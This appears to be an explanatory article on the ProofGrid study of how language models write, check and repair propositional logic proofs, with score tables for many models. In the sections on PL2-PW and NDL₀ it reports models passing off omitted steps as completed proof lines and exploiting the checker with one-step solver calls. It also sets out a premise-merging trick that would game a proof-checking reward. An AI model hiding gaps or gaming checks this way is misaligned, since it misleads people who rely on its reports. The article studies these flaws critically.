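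Letting models argue in English would avoid the dispute, but nobody has a reliable program for marking English proofs, and English often leaves unclear how long an assumption lasts. If a proof says "Suppose p holds", draws a conclusion and then turns to q, a reader may not know whether p is still assumed. In NDL, a closing brace marks where the assumption ends. A restricted form of English with fixed rules would remove the ambiguity, but models would also have to learn those rules from a prompt, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou expect the rules to be much longer than NDL's.

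### What goes wrong in the other proofs

The lenient checker records the first error that it can't repair or overlook. Arkoudas and Batzoglou sort these errors into six types.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Syntax beyond repair | a line of proof placed after a comment sign, so that it counts as part of the comment |
| Formula not available | a step that uses A when the proof has neither derived nor assumed A |
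| Misapplied rule | modus tollens on B→A and ¬B |
| Malformed assumption | "assume A_and_B", with an invented name where the formula should be |
| Wrong conclusion | a proof that ends with some formula other than the goal |
| Undefined name | a reference to premise-1 in a problem without premises |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's examples of misapplied rules look like plain fallacies, although they compare such mistakes to type errors in programming, somewhere between syntax and logic. Modus tollens derives ¬B from B→A and ¬A. Grok 4, a model from xAI, applied it to B→A and ¬B, from which nothing follows about A. If it rains, the street gets wet, but the street may also be wet on a dry day. Another of their examples applies disjunctive syllogism to ¬A∨B and ¬A. That rule requires one side of an "or" to be false in order to establish the other, but ¬A confirms the left side.

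Weaker models made more syntax errors, and some invented notation. GPT-4.1 once put a whole argument by cases into a single rule application, with smaller proofs nested inside the formulas. The lenient checker runs on Athena, a larger proof language that allows some modest inventions of this kind, but it rejected this one. Stronger models' errors were mostly logical. Arkoudas and Batzoglou see a progression in which models first learn what a proof looks like, then learn to write correct syntax, and only then are limited by their reasoning. That is plausible, but there is little evidence from the strongest models, because Claude Opus 4.5, at 99% accuracy, has only about four failed proofs to classify.

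Many models also worked through the problem inside the proof. Mistral's Magistral wrote long comments between steps and, after finding that an inference didn't work, tried another idea without deleting the failed one. More than 10% of Claude Opus 4's proofs contain remarks such as "Wait" or "Hmm". Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute this to poor self-control. Claude Opus 4's settings may be a better explanation for its remarks, since without extended thinking it had no separate place to try things out. Only OpenAI's reasoning models and the Gemini models, which all do their working before they answer, never did this. But Magistral is a reasoning model too, so the lack of a separate place to work can't explain every case.

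### A circular plan from GPT-5

A wrong plan can sound as good as a right one. One problem has the goal A∧C and four premises:

1. (B↔C)→(C∧(B∨¬A))
2. B→A
3. A→¬(B→¬C)
4. (A→B)∧(¬C∨A)

The hard part is proving A, which we do by contradiction. Suppose A is false. Then B is false by premise 2, and C is false by the right half of premise 4. Since B and C are both false, B↔C is true, so premise 1 gives C, a contradiction. Therefore A is true. Premise 3 then gives ¬(B→¬C), which is true only if B and C are both true, so C follows as well.

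GPT-5 first derived B→C and combined it with A→B to get A→C. Both steps are valid, though A→C follows more directly from premise 3. To prove A, it then argued by cases from ¬C∨A. The case A is immediate. For the case ¬C, the proof opens a block that assumes ¬C and then states A, the formula it is supposed to prove, without deriving it. The checker stopped there because A was not available. GPT-5's own result, A→C, shows that ¬C implies ¬A. This case can only end in a contradiction, and deriving one requires premise 1.

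GPT-5's description omits premise 1, which is enough to show that the plan fails. If A, B and C are all false, premises 2, 3 and 4 are true but the goal is false, so every valid argument needs premise 1. The same test works for every problem with separate premises, because the generator keeps a problem only if the goal depends on each of them. Any proof that omits a premise must therefore contain an error.

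Other plans are too vague to be wrong. DeepSeek V3 wrote one strategy in two long sentences that amount to "derive a contradiction from the premises", without specifying which contradiction or how to derive it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou didn't count how often plans were flawed or empty, because someone would have to read thousands of them or trust another model to do it. The instrumented scores show that GPT-5 failed on only 8% of the problems after repairs, or about 32 proofs, which puts a rough limit on how many failures its bad plans could have caused. For weaker models, it's unclear how many failed proofs began with a good plan. A program could find some of the bad plans by looking for proofs that leave a premise unused.

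## Which Boolean proofs do strong models still fail to write?

By early 2026, the best models could find a valid argument for nearly every problem in ProofGrid's basic writing task, even when they made mistakes in notation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave the same 24 models three harder tasks. The 200 problems in PL2-PW are about faulty circuits and need much longer proofs. PL3-PW has 300 problems whose premises often contain a hidden fact about counting, parity or graphs. PL4-PW has 200 short problems that are logically no harder than the basic ones, but models must write the proofs in a Hilbert system.

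Each cell of the table shows the percentage of problems solved after the marking program's repairs, followed by the strict score.

| Model | First run | Circuits (PL2-PW) | Hidden structure (PL3-PW) | Hilbert system (PL4-PW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 94 / 44 | 72 / 67 | 71 / 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 87 / 12 | 53 / 49 | 39 / 26 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 82 / 3 | 46 / 41 | 14 / 7 |
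| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 62 / 5 | 38 / 36 | 23 / 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 41 / 3 | 37 / 33 | 14 / 11 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 39 / 6 | 22 / 19 | 12 / 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 36 / 3 | 33 / 29 | 12 / 8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 26 / 1 | 48 / 36 | 16 / 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 14 / 10 | 44 / 41 | 14 / 14 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | May 2025 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 2 | 10 / 9 |
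| GPT-4o | April 2025 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |

### A circuit with a broken gate

A PL2-PW problem starts from a formula, which the generator reads as an electronic circuit with one gate per connective. Take (¬A∧B)∨(¬B∧A), which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. It has five gates. For each gate i, the generator adds an atom Gᵢ for the gate's output and an atom Nᵢ that means "gate i works normally". The premises describe what each gate does if it works:

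| Gate | Premise |
|---|---|
| 1 | N₁→(G₁↔¬A) |
| 2 | N₂→(G₂↔¬B) |
| 3 | N₃→(G₃↔(G₁∧B)) |
| 4 | N₄→(G₄↔(G₂∧A)) |
| 5 | N₅→(G₅↔(G₃∨G₄)) |

Two more premises are observations. The original formula is true, so the circuit's output should be true, but under ¬G₅ it is false. The goal is ¬N₁∨¬N₂∨¬N₃∨¬N₄∨¬N₅, meaning that at least one gate is broken.

To prove it, suppose all five gates work. If A is false and B is true, gate 1 gives G₁, gate 3 then gives G₃, and gate 5 gives G₅, which contradicts ¬G₅. If A is true and B is false, gates 2, 4 and 5 lead to the same contradiction.

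Real problems are larger. The median one has 10 premises, 18 atoms and 24 negation signs, so its truth table would have 262,144 rows. The generator also rewrites the premises, so the one for gate 1 might appear as ¬N₁∨(G₁↔¬A). The models' proofs were on average about ten times as long as those for the basic problems.

The same plan solves every PL2-PW problem, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge, so a model that works out how to solve one could in principle solve them all. PL2-PW is therefore a poor test of inventing proofs but a good test of carrying out a plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained almost perfect on the largest problems once its minor errors were repaired. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on small circuits than on large ones, where all three scored below 40%.

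### Valid arguments with mistakes in them

Strict scores on PL2-PW are very low, even for models that usually give a valid argument. GPT-5.1 gives a valid argument for 82% of the problems but a flawless proof for only 3%.

Longer proofs leave more room for slips, but length alone doesn't explain the failures. The lenient checker repaired or overlooked errors in Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs at a rate of 5.7 per hundred lines. If these errors were spread evenly and independently, a 60-line proof would be free of them only about 3% of the time. Gemini's strict score was 44%, so its errors must be concentrated in some proofs. A model that misremembers a rule and then misuses it throughout a proof would produce this pattern. In that case, a single error message from the checker might let the model fix many lines at once.

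Claude Opus 4.5 rarely completed a valid argument, but it had the lowest rate of repairable errors of any model (3.9 per hundred lines). About 70% of its valid arguments were also strictly correct, compared with 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14% for GPT-5.2.

One possible reason for Claude Opus 4.5's 14% is that it had fewer tokens for reasoning (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers limited its reasoning to 32,000 tokens in most calls and 12,000 in the rest, while GPT-5.2 could write up to 112,000, including its answer. Nobody has rerun Claude Opus 4.5 on these problems with a higher limit, so its score may reflect the settings more than the model. But token limits can't explain every difference between models, since GPT-5.1 solved twice as many problems as GPT-5 with the same limit.

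### "Detailed steps are omitted"

Models often submitted PL2-PW proofs with the difficult part missing. In one proof, DeepSeek V3 correctly starts by assuming the negation of the goal, then comments that "due to the complexity and length of the proof, detailed steps are omitted". The next line derives a contradiction from "derived_from_premises", which the proof never defines.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou searched the proofs' comments for words such as "omit", "skip", "brevity" and "skeleton". Such words appeared in 100 of DeepSeek V3's 200 proofs, 65 of o4-mini's, 62 of o3's and 17 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These counts are rough, because a word search will catch some comments that don't mark a gap and miss gaps that have no comment.

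o3 was more open about its failure on 20 of the problems, for which it returned an empty proof. In one case it apologized and predicted that a full solution would take several hundred lines, but DeepSeek R1 solved that problem in 62 lines and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 74.

A gap in a proof can be useful if it is marked. Lean's keyword "sorry" marks part of a proof as unfinished so that someone can return to it, and a model could use something similar to hand the missing part to another model. DeepSeek V3's proof instead presents the gap as a step. A proof checker catches this, but someone skimming the proof might miss it.

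### One kind of step instead of 24 rules

Detailed NDL proofs of the PL3-PW problems would be very long, so models write proofs in a simpler language, NDL₀. It keeps NDL's temporary assumptions but replaces all 24 rules with a single kind of step, "p from p₁, …, pₙ". The step is correct if every cited formula is available and the formulas together entail p, which a SAT solver checks. For example, "r from p, p→q, q→r" is one step in NDL₀ but takes two uses of modus ponens in NDL.

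A step may cite at most five formulas. Before the researchers added this limit, OpenAI's models wrote one-line proofs that derived the goal from all the premises at once, which left the entire problem to the solver.

A model could still get around the limit by merging premises. With 25 premises, it could form five conjunctions of five premises each and then derive the goal from those five formulas. This six-step proof would be correct but contain no reasoning, and 100 premises would take only 25 steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out this possibility but never saw a model do it. They suggest also limiting the number of premises inside the cited formulas. This would matter a great deal if someone used the checker to reward a model during training, since merging premises would then earn the reward on every problem with premises.

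One family of PL3-PW problems has an even simpler shortcut. The 15 De Bruijn problems place an odd number of atoms in a ring. The assumption is that if any two neighbours have the same truth value, then all the atoms are true, and the goal is to show that all the atoms are true. This follows because values can't alternate all the way round an odd ring, so some neighbours must match. Each problem puts the whole assumption into one long formula, P, within a goal of the form P→Q. NDL₀ lets a model assume P and write "Q from P", leaving the rest to the solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved all 15 problems, while GPT-5 solved 53% and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. These scores may partly reflect which models attempted such a large step.

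### A contradiction that only shows up in the whole

Sixty of the PL3-PW problems are Tseitin formulas, which are based on an unstated argument about odd and even numbers. A simple example uses a triangle with corners A, B and C and edges x (AB), y (BC) and z (CA), where all six letters are atoms. The premises are that each corner is true exactly when an odd number of its edges are true, and the goal is to prove ¬(A∧B∧C).

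Suppose all three corners are true. Then each corner has exactly one true edge, and adding these up gives three. But every edge touches two corners, so the sum counts each true edge twice and must be even. The same argument works for a graph of any size with an odd number of true corners.

Propositional formulas can't mention odd numbers directly, though. The premise for corner A might reach the model as four separate formulas:

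- ¬A∨x∨z
- ¬A∨¬x∨¬z
- A∨¬x∨z
- A∨x∨¬z

Corners B and C also have four formulas each. When A, B and C are all true, the twelve formulas contradict each other, though nothing in them looks wrong. The eight formulas for any two corners can all be true at once. For A and B, this happens when x is true and the other edges are false. Adding C's four formulas creates the contradiction. In any connected graph, leaving out a single corner removes the contradiction, so a model can't find it by looking for a few formulas that contradict each other.

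A model can solve the triangle by cases. If x is true, y and z must both be false, which makes C false. If x is false, y and z must both be true, which also makes C false. In a larger graph, though, each edge the model has to guess can double the number of cases.

A better method is to combine the corners one at a time. The premises for A and B together entail (A↔B)↔(y↔z), which no longer contains x. So if A and B are both true, y and z have the same value, and C is false. In a larger graph, the prover continues in the same way, recording at each step only whether the number of true edges leading out of the combined group is odd or even. If no corner has many edges, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. Resolution, a more restricted system that many automatic provers use, provably has no comparably short proofs for some of these graphs, but NDL₀ allows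 them. To use this method, a model has to identify parity as the quantity to track.

The 70 subset-cardinality problems instead depend on a hidden counting argument. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give an example with four points on the left, three on the right and seven lines between them. At least half of the lines at each left point must be selected, and at most half of the lines at each right point may be. Here that means at least one line at each left point and at most one at each right point, so at least four lines must be selected but at most three can be.

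Again, the formulas contain no numbers, only statements such as "if this line is selected, that one is not". The small example is still easy to solve without counting. One point on the left has only one line, so that line must be selected, and the rest follows step by step. Larger problems may not have such an easy first step.

### Where models succeed and fail on PL3-PW

Models do best when a problem lets them build up results in order. In 40 of the problems, the premises form a chain of implications from a known fact to the goal, with some implications rewritten to be harder to spot. On one of these, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 all found the same eight-step proof. The proof the researchers obtained from Vampire, a leading automatic prover, had 17 steps and an unnecessary detour through a contradiction.

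Ten other problems involve a pyramid of tasks. Each task can be done in two ways, and every task above the bottom row depends on the two below it. Checking every combination for the bottom row of the tallest pyramid would take 2,048 cases. It is much quicker to prove level by level that each task gets done, reusing the earlier results. Most of the strongest models solved all ten problems, though Grok 4 solved only six.

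Each of the 70 graph-colouring problems requires a proof that a network can't be coloured with three colours so that connected points always differ. In more than a dozen of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the colouring problem from the formulas alone, which don't mention colours or points. In one case, it found four points that were all connected to one another, so three colours could not be enough, and then wrote the proof by working through the possible colours. It presumably knew this fact already, so it wasn't reasoning from scratch, but most of the difficulty was in finding the four points in the formulas.

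No model solved 40% of the subset-cardinality problems. Problem size doesn't explain this, since some of the easier families have larger problems. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, can solve some of the other difficult problems. It solved about 216 of the 300 problems overall. Even if it had solved every problem outside the Tseitin and subset-cardinality families, it would still have needed at least 18 of the 60 Tseitin problems to reach that total.

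The failed proofs usually contain an ordinary logical mistake. In a proof for a Tseitin problem, GPT-5 derived A8 from A8∨¬A6 and ¬A6, the same misuse of "or" that appeared in the basic task. This proof also had an earlier syntax error. The researchers checked 30 of GPT-5's proofs that had failed on syntax and found that most also had logical mistakes later on, so fixing the syntax would not have made those proofs valid.

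In other cases, the model responded that the problem was impossible. For one such problem, GPT-5.2 answered that the goal did not follow and listed values for 13 atoms as a counterexample. The goal did follow, so those values must make at least one premise false. Checking them against the premises would have revealed the error and is far easier than writing the proof.

### Proving p→p in a Hilbert system

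PL4-PW uses the schemas A1 and A2, modus ponens and a third schema, A3:

- A3: (¬A→¬B)→((¬A→B)→A)

A3 is a form of proof by contradiction. If ¬A leads to both B and ¬B, then A is true. A3 makes the system complete. The schemas contain only "not" and "implies", so the generator rewrites the other connectives using these two, for example turning p∨q into ¬p→q.

Even p→p takes some planning:

| Line | Formula | Justification |
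|---|---|---|
| 1 | p→((p→p)→p) | A1 with A = p, B = p→p |
| 2 | (p→((p→p)→p))→((p→(p→p))→(p→p)) | A2 with A = p, B = p→p, C = p |
| 3 | (p→(p→p))→(p→p) | modus ponens, lines 2 and 1 |
| 4 | p→(p→p) | A1 with A = p, B = p |
| 5 | p→p | modus ponens, lines 3 and 4 |

The trick is to use p→p, the formula we want to prove, as part of the axiom instances on lines 1 and 2. This isn't circular, because A1 and A2 hold for any formulas. To prove (¬A→A)→A, o4-mini wrote these five lines with ¬A in place of p. It then added an instance of A3 that begins with ¬A→¬A and applied modus ponens once more.

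Most of the 200 problems come from the same generator as the basic task, and 185 of them have at least one premise. Arkoudas and Batzoglou chose short problems, averaging 21 symbols compared with 28 in the basic task. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 still solved fewer than a quarter of them, and accuracy fell quickly as the problems got longer.

When the strongest models misused modus ponens, they usually applied it to an implication p→q and a formula similar but not identical to p. Some models returned no proof at all, as o3 did for 102 of the 200 problems. Others wrote proofs that were far too long. One failed proof by Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2,045 lines, though most of the problems that at least one model solved have a proof of under 30 lines.

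Conventional provers can struggle with this style of proof too. Wernhard (2026), in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures*, gave several provers 1,374 propositional theorems from Metamath's library to prove using modus ponens and three schemas much like the ones above. With an hour for each theorem, Vampire proved 1,028 and leanCoP, a simpler prover, proved 92. Adding automatically generated lemmas raised Vampire's success rate from 74% to 94% and leanCoP's from 7% to 44%. A model writing a PL4-PW proof has no such lemmas and must derive everything it needs within the proof.

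### Getting rid of assumptions with the deduction theorem

People who work with Hilbert systems rarely search for such proofs directly. They use the deduction theorem to turn a proof of B from the premise A into a proof of A→B. The recipe is to go through the old proof from top to bottom and, for each line C, derive A→C instead:

| Line C in the old proof | What to write in the new proof |
|---|---|
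| the premise A | the five-line proof of A→A |
| an axiom or a different premise | C, then C→(A→C) by A1, then A→C by modus ponens |
| a result of modus ponens from B→C and B | (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C)) by A2, then modus ponens twice |

In the last case, the new proof already contains A→(B→C) and A→B, because B→C and B came earlier in the old one.

The recipe always works, but the proofs grow quickly. Removing a premise turns each line into three, except the premise itself, which becomes five. To prove (A→B)→((B→C)→(A→C)) without premises, we first derive C from the premises A, A→B and B→C, which takes five lines. Removing A gives 17 lines, removing B→C gives 53, and removing A→B gives 161. A careful person would skip many of the extra lines. For example, the Hilbert proof of transitivity (A→C from A→B and B→C) needs only seven lines, not 17.

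Arkoudas and Batzoglou propose an experiment to test whether models can use the deduction theorem, but they haven't run it. A model would first prove a goal from its premises in the Hilbert system, and then prove a version with the premises moved into the goal. If it can use the theorem, the second version should be only moderately harder. If it has to search for each proof from scratch, its score should drop sharply on the second version.

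Judging by the published proof lengths, some models may well have used the deduction theorem. Eight of ten leading models proved (¬A→¬B)→(B→A), each in 19 lines. The recipe produces the same length from a straightforward proof of B→A from the premise ¬A→¬B, if it uses the instance of A3 directly instead of expanding it. Four models proved ¬A→(A→B) in 25 lines, which is also the recipe's length with a similar shortcut. The models could also have remembered these proofs, since both formulas are standard textbook exercises. The proposed experiment would help settle this, especially with unfamiliar formulas.

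### Does the proof system change what models can prove?

NDL and the Hilbert system with A3 are both complete, so anything provable in one is provable in the other. But models succeed far more often in NDL. The table gives strict scores for the basic problems in NDL and the problems in PL4-PW.

| Model | NDL | Hilbert system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 55% |
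| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 8% |
| o3 | 53% | 6% |

The two problem sets differ, but the Hilbert set is easier, judging by size, so if anything the comparison understates the effect. Strict scores are also fairer here because the lenient checker allows more kinds of mistakes in NDL.

The number of rules doesn't seem to be what makes a proof system hard for models that learn the rules from a prompt, although Xia and colleagues guessed that fewer rules would be easier to learn. Models do quite well with NDL₀, which has only one kind of step. But a step in NDL₀ can cover a whole stretch of reasoning, while a step in the Hilbert system does very little, and the prover often has to work out a long axiom instance to make it possible.

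The scores on circuits and PL3-PW fit this explanation for some models but not others. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of the circuit problems in NDL but 44% of the PL3-PW problems in NDL₀, even though some PL3-PW problems come from families known to be hard. Grok 4 also did better on PL3-PW, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse. Because the two tasks use different problems, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the language. Giving models the same circuit problems in NDL₀ would be a simple way to find out.

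The low Hilbert scores may not be much of a limitation in practice. Someone who needs a Hilbert proof could ask a model for a natural-deduction proof and have a program translate it, using the deduction theorem to eliminate the temporary assumptions. But the low scores do show that a model can often find an argument that it can't then carry out in smaller steps, and a proof checker can't make up for that if the task requires the smaller steps.

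### The hardest set, and newer models

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also made a harder Hilbert set, PL4-PW-c, from 50 of the longer basic problems. Its problems average about 40 symbols, roughly twice as many as those in PL4-PW. They tested only eight strong models on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved six problems, GPT-5.2 solved three and Gemini 3 Pro solved one. Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model solved none.

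Newer models don't seem to have public scores on this set or on the three larger tasks. The ProofGrid study includes one result for GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5.2, on a different challenge. The model must fill in dozens of missing passages in each of 50 long NDL proofs, which are typically about 400 lines each. After repairs, GPT-5.4 completed 51% of the proofs, compared with 35% for GPT-5.2, 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Opus 4.5. So models within a single family were still improving rapidly in early 2026.

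A model that can run code could write a program that applies the deduction theorem, which would turn PL4-PW-c into a programming exercise. It is still unknown how many of PL4-PW-c's 50 problems a current model could solve in one attempt without tools.

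## Can models recognise an invalid proof, including their own?

A model that gets most hard proofs wrong would still be useful if it could tell which of its proofs are right, because it could discard the others and try again. Checking a proof should be easier than writing one, since it needs no search. Arkoudas and Batzoglou test this ability with PL1-PC, a set of 300 NDL proofs, about half of them wrong. An automatic prover wrote 38 of the proofs, and the researchers planted errors in some of those. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest, and any errors in those are the models' own. The median proof has 29 lines.

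A model must label each proof correct or incorrect. If it chooses incorrect, it must also quote the first faulty line, describe the error and classify it as syntax, type (a rule applied to formulas of the wrong form) or logic (for example, a step that uses an unavailable formula). The table covers ten of the 24 models and gives the percentage of proofs on which each met this full standard, and the percentage on which it at least chose the right label. The newest model dates from February 2026.

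| Model | Verdict and first error | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 92 |
| o3 | 82 | 92 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 73 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23 | 46 |

Accepting a valid proof requires no explanation, so the gap between the columns comes from the faulty proofs. o3's gap of 10 points represents 30 proofs, about a fifth of the faulty ones, that it correctly rejected but whose first error it misidentified. GPT-4o's gap represents 84 proofs, more than half of the faulty ones. Scoring only the verdict would not reveal these mistakes, just as scoring only the answer in satisfiability tests does not reveal bad reasoning.

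DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B have opposite biases. DeepSeek V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, while Llama accepted 84% of them, or about 252, at least about 90 of which must be faulty. Screening proofs with DeepSeek V3 would therefore discard nearly all the valid ones, and screening them with Llama would let most of the invalid ones through. The strongest models make few mistakes of either kind, but they accept a faulty proof somewhat more often than they reject a valid one.

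### Error reports that find no error

Some models report an error and then retract it in the same report. GPT-4.1 rejected a valid proof because of a line that derives B∨A from A. It first objected that B wasn't available, then acknowledged that the rule needs only A, looked for another error and found none. It ended the error description by stating that the description should be empty. Grok 4, a stronger model, wrote a page-long report on another proof, in which it used the word "wait" ten times and concluded that the proof was probably correct.

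The answer format may partly explain these errors. It suggests giving the verdict first, and a model that does so can't change its verdict after working through the proof in the description. This explanation fits GPT-4.1, which does no separate reasoning before it answers, better than Grok 4, which does. A long error description is a warning sign that the verdict may be wrong. DeepSeek V3's descriptions averaged 281 characters when it was right and 424 when it rejected a valid proof.

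Models also apply the same rule inconsistently across proofs. Disjunctive syllogism derives A from A∨¬B and B. The prompt explains that B and ¬B are complements in either order, but GPT-5 rejected this step on the grounds that B is not complementary to ¬B. GPT-5.2 raised the same kind of objection in several proofs, but it accepted similar steps in at least four others and explained in another why B does complement ¬B. A simple misreading of the prompt doesn't explain this inconsistency, because it would have led to the same verdict every time.

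### What length and nesting do

Proof length makes little difference to the better models up to about 50 lines. For a harder set, PL1-PC-c, the researchers used their own prover to generate 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, then planted one error in each of nine. These proofs average more than 200 blocks with temporary assumptions, typically nested about five levels deep. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 69% of the proofs, GPT-5.2 on 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 52% and GPT-5.4 on 48%. Their full scores were only two to four points lower.

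These results are poor, because a model that always answered "correct" would score 82% (41 of the 50 proofs are valid). Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 24 wrong verdicts. Only nine proofs are invalid, so it must have rejected at least about 15 valid ones.

To accept a valid proof, a model must avoid wrongly rejecting any of its lines. If it wrongly rejects 0.1% of lines, it will accept 94% of valid 60-line proofs but only 43% of valid proofs with 839 lines, the average length in PL1-PC-c. Length alone could therefore explain scores this low. Nesting may lower them further, but testing that fairly would require equally long proofs without nested assumptions.

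The 300 proofs in PL3-PC, another checking task, are mostly flat but much shorter, with a median of about 72 lines. They use NDL₀, the language with a single kind of step, so checking a proof means answering a long series of small entailment questions. Automatic provers wrote the proofs, and the researchers corrupted 53 of them, for example by negating the conclusion of a step. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% on the full task, Claude Opus 4.5 93%, GPT-5.2 84% and o3 83%. Since accepting everything would earn 82%, the results on the 53 faulty proofs are more informative:

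| Model | Rejected the proof | Also found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 64% |
| o3 | 75% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 2% |

DeepSeek V3's perfect record in the first column comes from rejecting all 300 proofs, valid or not.

Length again had little effect on the strong models, except on the 15 De Bruijn proofs about odd rings of atoms. The rings here have 11 to 39 atoms, so the formulas are very long, and some of the proofs run to hundreds of lines. All 24 models failed on 13 of these proofs, which account for nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures on PL3-PC.

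### Restoring a damaged proof

Two other tasks test whether a model understands a proof well enough to repair it. Proof masking hides individual formulas and rule names. Suppose that premise-1 is A→B, premise-2 is A, the goal is B∨C, and the proof reads:

1. MASK1 BY mp on premise-1, premise-2;
2. (B∨C) BY MASK2 on B, MASK3

Modus ponens gives B, so MASK1 is B. MASK3 has to be C, the other half of the conclusion. MASK2 is left-either, because right-either would need C to be available. Real problems mask 30% to 90% of such items, and one step in six is completely masked.

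Gap-filling removes stretches of a proof. In one example, the goal is E→D and one premise is C∨(A∧E). The proof assumes E, then shows that the case C leads to D. In the second case, which assumes A∧E, the remaining lines before the gap derive A and then E→D. This case must also end in D, so the model has to derive E from A∧E and apply modus ponens with E→D.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved after repairs to minor errors.

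| Model | Masking (300 proofs) | Gap-filling (200 proofs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 79 | 90 |
| o3 | 75 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 |

Filling gaps in a proof can be harder than writing a whole one. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% of the basic proof-writing problems but only 75% of the gap-filling ones. A model writing its own proof can choose any strategy, but to fill gaps it has to work out the strategy someone else used.

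Models also struggle to restore long proofs. On 50 masked proofs of 323 to 946 lines, GPT-5.4 scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34%, GPT-5.2 32% and Claude Opus 4.5 6%, although almost every step had something visible to work from. Opus 4.5 came last here but first at checking long proofs, and GPT-5.4 did the reverse. The scores are imprecise because each set has only 50 problems, but they suggest that a model's skill at producing proofs is a poor predictor of its skill at checking them.

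### Steps that a model writes and then rejects

In one of its PL3-PW proofs, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from A16∨A15. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked it separately whether A15 follows, it answered no and gave a counterexample in which A16 is true and A15 is false. They repeated this test with nine strong models, taking one faulty step from each proof that contained a logical error. The models rejected all 928 of their own faulty steps, gave suitable counterexamples and, on average, rated the questions between trivial and easy.

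The researchers call this epistemic instability and measure it with an Epistemic Stability Index (ESI), which compares two sets of a model's judgements. Here, x is the share of a model's proofs that contain at least one step the model rejects in isolation:

ESI = 1 − log(1 + γx) / log(1 + γ)

The constant γ, which the researchers set to 5, controls how heavily the index penalises a small number of contradictions. If a model writes ten proofs and two contain a step that it would reject, x is 0.2 and the index is 1 − log 2 / log 6, or about 0.61. The index is 1 if no proof contains such a step and 0 if every proof does.

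| Model | Proofs with a step the model rejects (of 300) | Share | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |

A proof by GPT-5.2 has a 19% chance of contradicting the model's own judgement. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the chance at nearly 40% because they wrongly interpret the index as a probability, although its logarithm exaggerates small shares.

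The index also favours models that often return no readable proof. o3 solved half as many of these problems as Claude Opus 4.5 but has a higher ESI. Many of o3's proofs were empty or unreadable, so they contained no step that it could reject.

### Slips or contradictions?

Arkoudas and Batzoglou find this behaviour very unlike that of a competent mathematician, who would not keep making errors that he or she considers trivial. But there are more innocent explanations, which I think account for a good part of the result.

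One explanation for GPT-5 rejecting all 160 of its own faulty steps is sampling noise. Models choose their words partly at random, and the researchers selected these steps because they were wrong. A model that makes occasional random slips will usually get the same question right the second time. GPT-5 made a logical error on about 4% of its proof lines. If it were just as error-prone when judging single steps, it would still reject about 154 of the 160, so the 100% figure is much less surprising than it looks.

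Noise doesn't fully explain the difference. The same calculation for all nine models predicts about 26 missed errors among the 928 steps, and there were none. The models therefore seem to reason more reliably about a step on its own. The researchers report that GPT-5.2 gives the right answer about A15 however often they ask, but they don't say whether it would repeat the mistake if it wrote the proof again from the same point.

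The separate question is also easier because it spells the formulas out, while a proof refers to earlier formulas by labels, which a model can mix up. Gemini 3.1 Pro once derived A4 from A10 and premise-16, which is A4→A10. The step would have been valid with premise-15, ¬A4→¬A10, so the model may have cited the wrong premise. But mixed-up labels can't explain some errors, such as deriving a contradiction from A6 and ¬A7.

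Finally, the wording of the question may lead models to answer "no". The test contained no valid steps, so a model that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. The counterexamples make blind rejection unlikely, but we don't know how often these models would reject a valid step of their own. Adding valid steps to the test would show this. Asking about each step inside the unfinished proof, with its original labels, would show how much the context matters.

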